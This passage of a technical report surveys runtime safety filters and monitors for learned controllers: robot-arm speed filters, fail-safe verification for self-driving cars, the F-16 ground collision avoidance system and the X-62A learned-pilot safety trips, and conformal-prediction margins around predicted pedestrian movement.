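The main difficulty was that a safety filter can make a learned policy fail. If a filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a hand, the arm may end up in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, and the policy may be unable to continue from there. The PACS filter therefore changes only the arm's speed along the policy's path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs. PACS also turns a whole chunk of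 actions into one smooth trajectory before checking it, because checking each action separately would require the arm to stop at every point or skip some.

In one task, the arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones, and no contact was allowed while the arm was moving. In another, it took blocks from a moving hand, with an energy limit of 0.265 J for free contact and 0.014 J for clamping. In the third, it put a forkful of food into a mouth, with a limit of 0.001 J to protect the eyes. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg would have to slow to about 2 cm/s to stay within that limit. The 30 counted runs of the feeding task used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, but the researchers also tried the task with a real person.

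Averaged over the tasks, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. The filter prevented all safety violations, whereas without it every run broke a safety constraint at some point and the arm was in violation 56% of the time. A violation means the arm was moving too fast given where the person could have been, so most violations would not have led to an injury. SmolVLA was tested only on the handover task because it struggled with the other two.

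Römer and colleagues also compared PACS with a control barrier function, which can steer the arm off its path. On the sorting task, the barrier function succeeded in 43% of runs and PACS in 80%. In simulation, the rates were 4% and about 70%, but switching from the original controller to PACS's way of moving the arm also lowered success considerably there, even with the safety check off. The results fit the explanation that the policy performs poorly once the arm leaves its path, though training the policy to recover from such positions might narrow the gap.

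Because the arm stays on its path, it will stop safely and wait if an object blocks that path permanently. Jun and Joa tried to solve the same problem with several candidate paths. Römer and colleagues leave planning around such objects to future work.

### Cars that avoid causing accidents

Before SARA shield, researchers at TUM used the same approach for self-driving cars. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published their method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 and called it *online verification* because the proof happens while the car is driving. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software computes every movement that other road users could make within the traffic rules over the next three to six seconds. The car may follow a path only if the path is free of foreseeable collisions and an emergency manoeuvre is available.

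The software has to assume that other road users move lawfully. A person next to a robot arm can't go far in half a second, but an oncoming car can cross the centre line in a moment. If the software allowed for that, it would find almost no safe way to drive along a two-way road. Because of this assumption, the method aims only to ensure that the car doesn't cause an accident, and it can't rule out that someone else will drive into it. For example, the software ignores vehicles following in the car's own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance.

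Pek and Althoff give the details in a companion paper, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a comfortable route based on what other road users will most likely do. The software checks this route against everything they could lawfully do and finds the last point from which the car could still escape. It then plans an emergency manoeuvre from that point, either braking or swerving into another lane. Pek and Althoff do not use machine learning for this manoeuvre because they want the emergency planner to be auditable and always fast enough.

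The manoeuvre has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as driving far enough behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car, the required distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the car's speed and braking deceleration, $v_b$ and $a_b$ are those of the vehicle ahead, and $\delta$ is the car's reaction time. With the settings from the test drives (4 m/s² for the car, 5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 s), two vehicles driving at 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h, need a gap of about 9 m.

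Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. This planner did not react to a foam car ahead, and the emergency manoeuvre stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The researchers designed these simple scenarios, so the experiments show that a car can carry out the manoeuvres but not how often it would need them.

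To estimate that, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17 km route between Munich and a suburb, then ran the software on the recordings. They reported the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 (1.64%) failed, meaning the software would have started an emergency manoeuvre. They judged 47 of these justified. In 26 of the 47, the driver had followed too closely, in three a pedestrian had stepped into the road, and in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain to show that the road was safe.

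The other 54 were false refusals. In 33 of them, the software lacked right-of-way rules, so it expected vehicles to turn in front of the car when those vehicles were required to wait. Seven came from a vehicle that had left the mapped area, and 14 from numerical failures in the software that plans the manoeuvre. The longest needless manoeuvre lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The missing rules made the software too cautious, but the opposite mistake, such as a map that wrongly gives the car priority, would make the software accept dangerous routes.

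Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* that the 2020 method ensures collision-free travel in "certain specified road and traffic environments". A separate German project, PRORETA 5, later tested a less demanding kind of prediction in a prototype car in city traffic. Maldonado, Clemens and colleagues (2024) report that the project's software predicts the *most likely* paths of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, plans a route around them, and then uses logical rules to keep the route free of collisions.

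## Aircraft flown by machine-learned pilots

Most evidence for runtime checks so far comes from simulations, laboratory trials and short test drives, but fighter aircraft have a longer record. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a predictive check that keeps human pilots from flying into the ground. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has also let machine-learned pilots fly a modified F-16, with an older and simpler safety system in place.

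### Pulling up at the last moment

Hard turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness, and pilots sometimes become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. An undamaged aircraft may then fly into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

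In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog (2009), who managed the project at NASA, describes how the collision avoidance software works. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. In a recovery, after a short delay, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs. The software also scans a stored terrain map ahead of the aircraft and keeps only the highest point in each distance band. This may overstate the height of the ground, but understates it only if the map is wrong or too coarse. In a version for civil aircraft, the FAA VAIL project adds a height buffer to cover errors in the aircraft's measured position, the predicted path and the map.

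The pilot keeps control as long as the predicted recovery clears the terrain. Just before the recovery would no longer clear the terrain, the autopilot flies it and then hands control back.

A simple aircraft model gives a sense of the heights involved. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use one in which an aircraft with level wings changes its pitch angle $\theta$ and height $H$ at the rates

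$$\dot\theta=\frac{g}{V}(N-\cos\theta),\qquad \dot H=V\sin\theta$$

where $V$ is the speed, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $N$ the load in g. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the height lost while pulling out of a dive at angle $\gamma$:

$$\Delta H=\frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{N-\cos\gamma}{N-1}$$

At 200 m/s and 5 g, the aircraft loses about 135 m of altitude pulling out of a 30° dive and 480 m pulling out of a 60° dive. If the delay and the roll together take one second, it loses another 100 m or 173 m, respectively. The recovery therefore has to start at least 235 m above the terrain in the shallower dive and about 650 m in the steeper one, plus the buffer. An alarm with a fixed height would have to be set for the steepest dive, so it would go off throughout any low-level flight.

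### Why preventing crashes comes third

Skoog's design criteria, in order of priority, are that the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot, and must prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks avoiding a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. An unnecessary 5 g pull could spoil an attack or take the aircraft towards another aircraft.

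Needless recoveries are rare because the system acts late. According to Aviation Today (2018), it takes over only after the point where an alert pilot would have reacted. The test team measured this with the *available reaction time*, the number of seconds left before a recovery would come too late. Crews aimed the aircraft at a mountain with at least four seconds available on the early runs, then three, two and 1.5. They simulated every run beforehand and stopped shortening the time when they reached the limit of their comfort. In the 30° dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 150 m of height. The campaign took 141 flight hours and included about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. On the last flight the team also flew low among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to look for needless recoveries, according to the U.S. Air Force.

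Under the "do no harm" rule, the software intervenes only if a recovery is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. If its data look unreliable, the human pilot stays in control. A filter on a warehouse robot instead stops the robot when in doubt. Both choices make sense because a trained pilot is usually right and a stationary warehouse robot rarely hurts anyone. If an unproven learned controller replaced the pilot, leaving it in control in doubtful cases would be much harder to justify.

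The engineers also had to decide whether the pilot or the autopilot should have control if they disagree during a recovery. They first let the pilot always override the system. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, they changed their minds after tests in which even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum safe height.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

AFRL's official count, on an undated page, is that Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Other counts are higher. The manufacturer, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* (2026) adds three F-22s. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019.

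The clearest cases are those in which the pilot was unconscious. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two, both over the Nevada test range. The system acted at about 2,600 feet (790 m) in one and 4,000 feet (1,220 m) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The number of saves can't confirm that figure, because none of these counts includes needless recoveries or crashes that happened anyway. There is better evidence that automatic recovery works where warning the pilot does not. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that Auto GCAS significantly reduced such crashes on military fighters after systems that relied on the pilot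 had failed to do so. They also tested an experimental version on light aircraft for 61.3 flight hours and found few needless activations.

### Learned pilots in a real fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School rebuilt so experimental software could fly it. In December 2022, machine-learned agents flew it for the first time, in 12 test flights over 16 days. Some agents came from an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) project and others from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The agents fought simulated opponents. AFRL reports that engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

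The tests ended in September 2023 with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts the 21 flights before the dogfights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. Officials have not disclosed who won.

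Engineers had trained the agents in simulation and added some rules late. According to the magazine, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added one before the live flights. Pilots then found that one company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, engineers added a rule linking closing speed to distance, which improved the next tests. The company aimed for near-zero safety violations and required agents to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Its engineers also found that simulation did not exactly match flight.

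A separate system limited what the agents could do. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, and that engineers proved them in the late 1990s and left them unchanged for these flights. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. He rated every test low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16. The trips made the fast revisions to the agents possible, because the safety case did not depend on which agent was aboard.

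Two safety pilots flew in the aircraft and could disconnect the agent themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to in the dogfights, and Ryan Hefron, the DARPA programme manager, said the same about the earlier flights.

### What the flights tested

That record provides little evidence about the learned pilots. If nobody had to step in during any of 21 flights, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that a human has to step in on fewer than about 13% of flights. Even that assumes the software stayed the same, and the team kept changing it. The published accounts do not report how often the safety trips fired, so a reader cannot tell whether the agents stayed well inside the limits or the trips kept them there. A flight on which no trip fires also does not test whether the trips work.

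Singletary and colleagues tested a safety system directly, on the same aircraft, by having a human pilot try to break its limits. Their filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

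The engineers choose the positive number $\beta$. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When $\beta h$ is 0.7, the pilot and the backup turn each have about half the control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the aircraft flies only the backup turn, which stays within the limits according to the model. As with the predictive safety filter, the proof requires no assumption about the pilot.

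In September 2024, the filter passed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to leave that band, and kept it out of a closed airspace while the pilot rolled towards the boundary for about 25 seconds. The flights also exposed weaknesses. The filter capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the actual load exceeded that by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down because the filter kept returning partial control to a pilot who was still pushing towards the limit. The filter also began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor. The paper reports these faults plainly, although Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of technology.

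A human trying to break the limits makes a good test, but a learned agent may give commands that no human would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a simulation in which a related filter supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on a model of the X-62A. The network broke no limits after the researchers tuned the filter's settings.

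Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, looked for unusual commands before learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large jet drone, in July 2023. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and checked whether the safeguards would cope. One safeguard clipped each command to a permitted range. It did not block dangerous combinations of permitted commands or take earlier commands into account, so an agent could have rocked the drone harder and harder with commands that were each acceptable. Another switched the agent off at set altitudes and speeds, but testers could not easily change those values, so they could only test it by flying to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control. Bowers and Thomas called the safeguards "effective but imperfect". Their analysis came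 so late that the team could only work around the problems with stricter test procedures, so they recommended doing it during design.

### Flights since the dogfights

The Air Force has since given learned agents harder tasks and more aircraft. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that they trained the agents in simulation and then flew them on the X-62A. In tests that ended in April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

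A parallel test that month put another company's agent on the X-62A and tried out improved safety rules meant to keep it within limits set by the operator. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for the rules. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 in Florida, one of several that the Air Force has converted without changing their core software. Among fighters, learned agents are therefore no longer confined to the X-62A, but a pilot in the F-16's cockpit can still take back control with a switch.

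### The pattern in ASTM F3269

Engineers in civil aviation normally show that flight software is safe by controlling and documenting how they develop it, but nobody yet knows how to do this fully for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers run-time assurance as an alternative. A function that has not been assured in the normal way may run as long as a monitor watches the aircraft and a recovery function can take over. The monitor and recovery function must meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment of the particular aircraft calls for. The 2017 edition covered only drones, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft in general.

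The systems in this section all fit the pattern, although engineers built some of them before the standard existed:

| System | Who or what flies | Monitor | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Compares a predicted pull-up with a terrain map | Roll level, pull up at 5 g |
| X-62A safety trips | Learned agent | Checks more than 200 limits | Stabilise, then hand over to the safety pilot |
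| Singletary and colleagues' filter | Human pilot trying to break limits | Simulates a turn and finds the smallest margin | Level 180-degree turn |

The pattern resembles the Simplex design described in the section on predictive safety filters. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), engineers at Collins Aerospace accepted that a learned component "may still contain surprises", but argued that the architecture would keep them from affecting safety. That holds only for surprises that the monitor can measure. An agent could fly towards another aircraft while staying within all 200 limits, unless one of them concerned separation. For the same reason, LeClair and colleagues want the collision system to be independent of the autopilot, and want strict management of the terrain database.

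### What carries over to robots on the ground

Some of the test methods would transfer directly to robots. Engineers could measure a robot's margin in seconds, shorten it in steps, and hire someone to attack the limits, as the F-16 teams did. They could also show bystanders clearly whether the learned controller or the backup is controlling the robot.

Other aviation results depend on conditions that a household robot does not have. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the mountains on its map do not move. A kitchen robot picks up objects of unknown weight, and its surroundings change whenever someone moves a chair. Even in aviation, the strongest results concern fixed limits. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work, and in the X-62A dogfights, where the main hazard was a moving aircraft, two people were on board to step in.

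The recovery is also simpler for an aircraft. Auto GCAS always rolls level and pulls up. A robot helping someone out of a chair can neither freeze nor let go, so it needs a different recovery there than when it is carrying hot water or standing on a stair, and each recovery has to be tested. If none of the 1,600 recoveries in the F-16 campaign had failed, that would show with 95% confidence that the manoeuvre fails less than about 0.2% of the time in similar conditions. Dividing 1,600 trials among 20 recoveries would leave 80 trials of each, and the bound for each would rise to almost 4%, even with no failures.

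## Statistical bounds on predicted human movement

The shield for robot arms allows for every movement a hand could make before the arm stops. That rule restricts a mobile robot more, because it takes longer to stop. While the warehouse robot from the first section brakes from 1.2 m/s, it rolls 0.75 m and a person can walk 1.6 m. The robot could therefore keep moving only while nobody was within about 2.35 m, so in a busy hospital corridor it would hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

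The alternative is to predict where each person will probably go and add a margin that was large enough in, say, 95% of past cases. The robot can then move more freely, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. *Conformal calibration* is a simple way to set the margin from recorded prediction errors.

### Turning past errors into a margin

Suppose a neural network predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Engineers take 99 recorded walks that they did not use to train the network and measure the error in each, which is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. They then take the 95th smallest error. If it is 0.40 m, they draw a circle of radius 0.40 m around each new prediction. The circle will contain the pedestrian with at least 95% probability.

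If the new walk arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95 in 100 chance of taking one of the lowest 95. The proof does not depend on how people walk or how good the network is, and a poor network only makes the circle larger.

With $K$ recorded errors and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, the engineers pick the error in position

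$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $p$ is larger than $K$, the data are too few to give any finite margin. The engineers therefore need at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ errors, which is 19 for a 95% bound, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

The filter then keeps the robot's distance from the predicted position at or above the sum of the margin and the required safety distance. With a margin of 0.40 m and a safety distance of 0.5 m, the robot stays at least 0.9 m from the predicted position. If the pedestrian is within 0.40 m of that position, the robot and pedestrian are at least 0.5 m apart.

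*Exchangeability* is the assumption that old and new cases arise in the same way. Formally, it means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability.

### Bounding a whole path

A filter that looks 20 steps ahead needs a circle for every step, and the person has to stay inside all of them. If each circle had a 5% failure rate and the failures were independent, the person would stay inside all 20 only 36% of the time.

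The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5% error rate evenly among the steps, so that each may fail 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the individual chances, so the total stays within 5%. But a 0.25% failure rate requires at least 399 calibration walks. With exactly 399, each circle's radius is the largest error recorded at that step, so one unusual walk can determine it.

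The even split is also too cautious. Someone who has strayed from the prediction at step 10 has usually still strayed at step 11, so adding up the chances of failure at each step overstates the total risk. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a better method. Errors usually grow with time, so the method divides the error at each step by a typical size for that step, taken from separate recordings. Each recorded walk's score is its largest scaled error, and the engineers calibrate this single score.

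The survey compares the methods on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps (2.5 seconds), with a 95% target. With an even split, the circles contained the whole path 99.4% of the time, so they were larger than necessary. With the single score, the circles were smaller and contained the whole path 94.6% of the time, slightly below the target.

Replanning reduces the margins further. If the robot replans at every step, the proof needs only the errors in one-step-ahead predictions, which are usually the smallest. However, the proof assumes that a safe plan exists each time. The predictive safety filter could always fall back on the rest of its old plan because its constraints did not change. Here the constraints can change, because a new prediction may place a pedestrian in the path of the old plan. Lindemann and colleagues call a full solution an open problem.

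### The 2023 pedestrian filter

Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, put such margins into a safety filter for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. A neural network predicts the path of every nearby pedestrian for the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds.
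2. The system adds the calibrated margin for each step.
3. It simulates the controller over the same period to see which path the controller would take.
4. A second neural network, the filter, outputs a path that stays close to the controller's path but outside the margins.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the filtered path, and the cycle starts again.

The researchers tested the filter in simulation with a failure rate of 1%. The "pedestrians" were software agents trained to imitate socially acceptable walking. The researchers also trained a version of the filter for ORCA, a cautious rule-based method of avoiding collisions. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with four pedestrians:

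| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 49 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Learned controller with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 |

The filter prevented about four fifths of the learned controller's collisions and added 0.8 seconds to each trip. A version of the filter that assumed bell-shaped prediction errors took 10.05 seconds. Unfiltered ORCA, a cautious method, collided less often than the filtered learned controller but finished fewer trips.

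Ten collisions in 1,000 runs is exactly the 1% that the researchers allowed, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, so the result doesn't confirm the guarantee. The paper's formula also splits the 1% over 80 steps, which requires at least 7,999 calibration walks. With the 1,000 walks the researchers had, the formula gives an infinite margin, so they must have calculated their margins some other way.

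The filter does not strictly enforce the margins either. Training penalized the network for entering them, so it learned to avoid them, but it can still enter one. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the network has learned to satisfy the constraints.

Later work has improved on the even split, as the survey's comparison shows. It has also addressed the 2023 paper's assumption that the robot does not affect how people move.

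### An average over people and data sets

The 95% in such a bound is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 99 walks, about one set in twenty gives a circle that contains the pedestrian less than 91% of the time, and the engineers cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

Engineers who want to be 95% confident that their own circle works at least 95% of the time can use a stricter rule. With 1,000 walks, they would pick the 990th smallest error instead of the 951st. The rule gives no finite margin with only 99 walks.

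Second, the bound averages over situations. Suppose 90% of the people a robot meets are adults walking steadily, and its circles contain them 99% of the time. The other 10% are running children, and the circles contain them only 59% of the time. The overall rate is still 95%, but the rate that matters when a child runs towards the robot is 59%, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee 95% for every individual situation without further assumptions. Engineers can train another network to estimate how hard each prediction is, and enlarge the circle in hard cases. This probably helps the child, but the guarantee still holds only on average. If engineers can sort people into groups and have enough recordings of each, they can calibrate each group separately.

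The bound also applies to failed predictions rather than injuries. Someone who leaves the circle may be walking away from the robot, so collisions should be rarer than failed predictions. But the bound doesn't limit how far outside the circle a person may be when a prediction fails.

### When the robot changes how people walk

Exchangeability fails if people react to the robot. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait if the same car accelerates, so recordings made around the slow car no longer represent how people will move. Recalibrating does not immediately solve this, because new recordings change the margin, which changes how the robot drives and therefore how people walk.

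Strawn and colleagues checked for this effect by grouping their simulated runs by how close the agents came to one another. The prediction errors looked nearly identical in three of the four groups. Errors in the fourth group, where the agents stayed farthest apart, looked somewhat different, but that group had less data. This is reassuring for those software agents, but people might react to a robot in ways the agents did not.

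Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly until behaviour settles. They prove that it will settle if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. For example, the process settles if a 10 cm change leads to a 5 cm change, then a 2.5 cm change, but it may never settle if a 10 cm change leads to a 12 cm change. In simulations with two or three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. The guarantee applies only to the settled state, so the robot needs other protection until then.

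Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep the guarantee at every round, including just after a controller update. They start with a margin large enough for any controller they might use, such as 2 m, and record how people move. Before each update, they limit how far the change could shift anyone's path:

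$$\max_t \lVert y_t(\pi_{\text{new}})-y_t(\pi_{\text{old}})\rVert \le \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

$y_t(\pi)$ is the person's position at time $t$ when the robot uses controller $\pi$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly people react to a change in the robot's commands. If the recordings give a margin of 1.2 m and a controller update could shift a person's path by at most 0.3 m, the new margin is 1.5 m. After the update, the engineers record people's movements again and may be able to reduce the margin.

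This solves the problem of updates only if somebody knows $\beta$. The researchers could calculate it for a simulated pedestrian, but a real person might stop suddenly in response to a small change in the robot's speed. Their method also plans the whole movement in advance, so the robot does not adjust its path during a run.

People can also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as traffic density, visibility and social norms (*When Environments Shift*, 2026). If engineers can bound how much the new conditions differ from the old, they can enlarge the margin to match. But a large difference may require an infinite margin, and the robot freezes again.

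### Adjusting the margin while the robot moves

*Adaptive conformal inference* does not assume exchangeability at all. It changes the permitted failure rate after every prediction, depending on whether the last one was right:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

The target failure rate is $\delta$, and $\delta_t$ is the rate the robot uses to set its margin at step $t$. If the person was outside the circle, $e_t$ is 1; otherwise it is 0. The engineers choose $\gamma$, which controls how fast the margin reacts.

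Suppose the target miss rate is 5% and $\gamma$ is 0.02. After a miss, $\delta_t$ falls by 0.019, so the next circle is larger. After a correct prediction, it rises by 0.001, so the next circle may be slightly smaller. One miss cancels out 19 correct predictions, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 5%. If $\delta_t$ starts at 0.05, three misses in a row push it below zero. The circle then becomes infinite and cannot miss. The first 1,000 predictions can therefore include at most 53 misses, whatever people do.

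At ten predictions a second, 1,000 predictions take 100 seconds, so the rule permits a miss about every two seconds. These misses can happen when someone is close to the robot. The rule can make this more likely, because it shrinks the margin while predictions are easy. A robot that has spent ten minutes among people walking in straight lines will have narrow margins when a child runs out of a doorway. The margin grows only after predictions fail, and in the 0.3 seconds that three misses take, a child running at 3 m/s covers 0.9 m.

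The long-run average is still useful because it keeps the margins reasonable when a robot moves from a quiet ward to a crowded entrance. A sudden series of misses is also a good reason to slow down. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies the technique to runtime checks like those in this report.

### Warnings learned from a person who presses stop

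Conformal calibration can also help with dangers that are hard to write as a formula, such as flying uncomfortably close to furniture. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watched recordings of a drone and stopped each one when the flight looked unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at each of those moments and warns when a new state resembles a stored one.

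To set its warning threshold, the system measures the distance from each stored unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 unsafe states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest of these distances. On average, at most 20% of future unsafe flights will then pass without a warning. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, whose number depends on how well the similarity measure separates safe states from unsafe ones. The researchers reduced false alarms by also comparing each new state with safe flights.

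The method needs few examples and can use camera images. In one test, an author watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Across repeated tests with different ways of compressing the images, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Each check took 0.4 to 24 milliseconds.

A simulated drone collided in 52% of its flights when its controller had no information about where the obstacles were. The researchers tried two ways of using the warnings, with 50 flights each. In the first, the original controller flew the drone until its plan entered the suspicious region, and then a backup steered the drone towards a recorded safe flight. This reduced collisions to 14%. In the second, they changed the controller itself so that it avoided the region, and collisions fell only to 32%.

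The second result was worse because the region described where the *original* controller had failed. The modified controller avoided those places and instead collided at the corners of obstacles, where the system had no examples. The update had broken exchangeability, as updates can, and the warnings did not indicate this. Feldman and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recalibrating for a new controller without new recordings.

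They also measured the effect of changing the surroundings. When all the calibration flights started on one side of a room, the miss rate rose sharply as more of the test flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the calibration flights started on the other side, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target whatever the mix of test flights. Including some examples of each kind of failure therefore mattered more than matching how often each occurs.

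### How small risks add up

A robot makes so many movements that a small error rate can still produce many errors. In *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026), Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.9% it would still make ten. If mistakes are independent, a 99% reliable robot has a 37% chance of making none in 100 movements.

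Most mistakes will be harmless, but the harmful fraction has to be very small. If one mistake in 1,000 hurt someone, a robot that made 100 mistakes a day would injure a person about every ten days, and a fleet of 100 such robots would injure about ten people a day.

Conformal calibration can't easily reach much lower failure rates. To limit failures to one a year at 10,000 movements a day, engineers would need a failure rate of about one in 3.65 million, which requires at least 3.65 million calibration cases. All of them would have to come from the same controller, working among people who behave the same way. One robot would need a year to collect them. A fleet could do it faster, but each software update could make the data outdated.

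Statistical margins therefore make sense for choosing a route through a crowd, where a failed prediction usually causes only a detour or a sudden stop. In the last second before a possible contact, the robot still needs a limit on its speed or contact energy that holds even when the prediction is wrong.

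## Predicting outcomes from camera images with learned world models

Every check described so far starts from quantities that engineers can measure and write down, such as distance, speed or contact energy. Many everyday accidents cannot be described this way. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out, but the distance between the gripper and the bag does not predict the spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a "latent safety filter" that learns to predict such accidents from camera images.

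### Why a spill has no ready equation

A conventional filter, like the one for the cart, needs a formula for the safety margin in any state and another that predicts the state that follows an action. Both are extremely hard to write for an open bag of Skittles. The cameras don't show where the sweets lie inside the bag, and even someone who knew their positions would have to model how the soft bag folds and how the sweets slide out. The same difficulty arises when a robot pulls a mug out of a crowded cupboard, or works among blocks that it may push and tilt but must not topple.

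People can easily recognise a spill in a picture, and the filter builds on that. It also has to keep the robot out of states where nothing has fallen yet but no movement of the arm can prevent a spill, such as just after the robot has jerked the bag of sweets upwards. To identify these states, the filter needs a way to work backwards from the spill.

### The encoder, the dynamics and the failure classifier

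The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action. The model has two parts:

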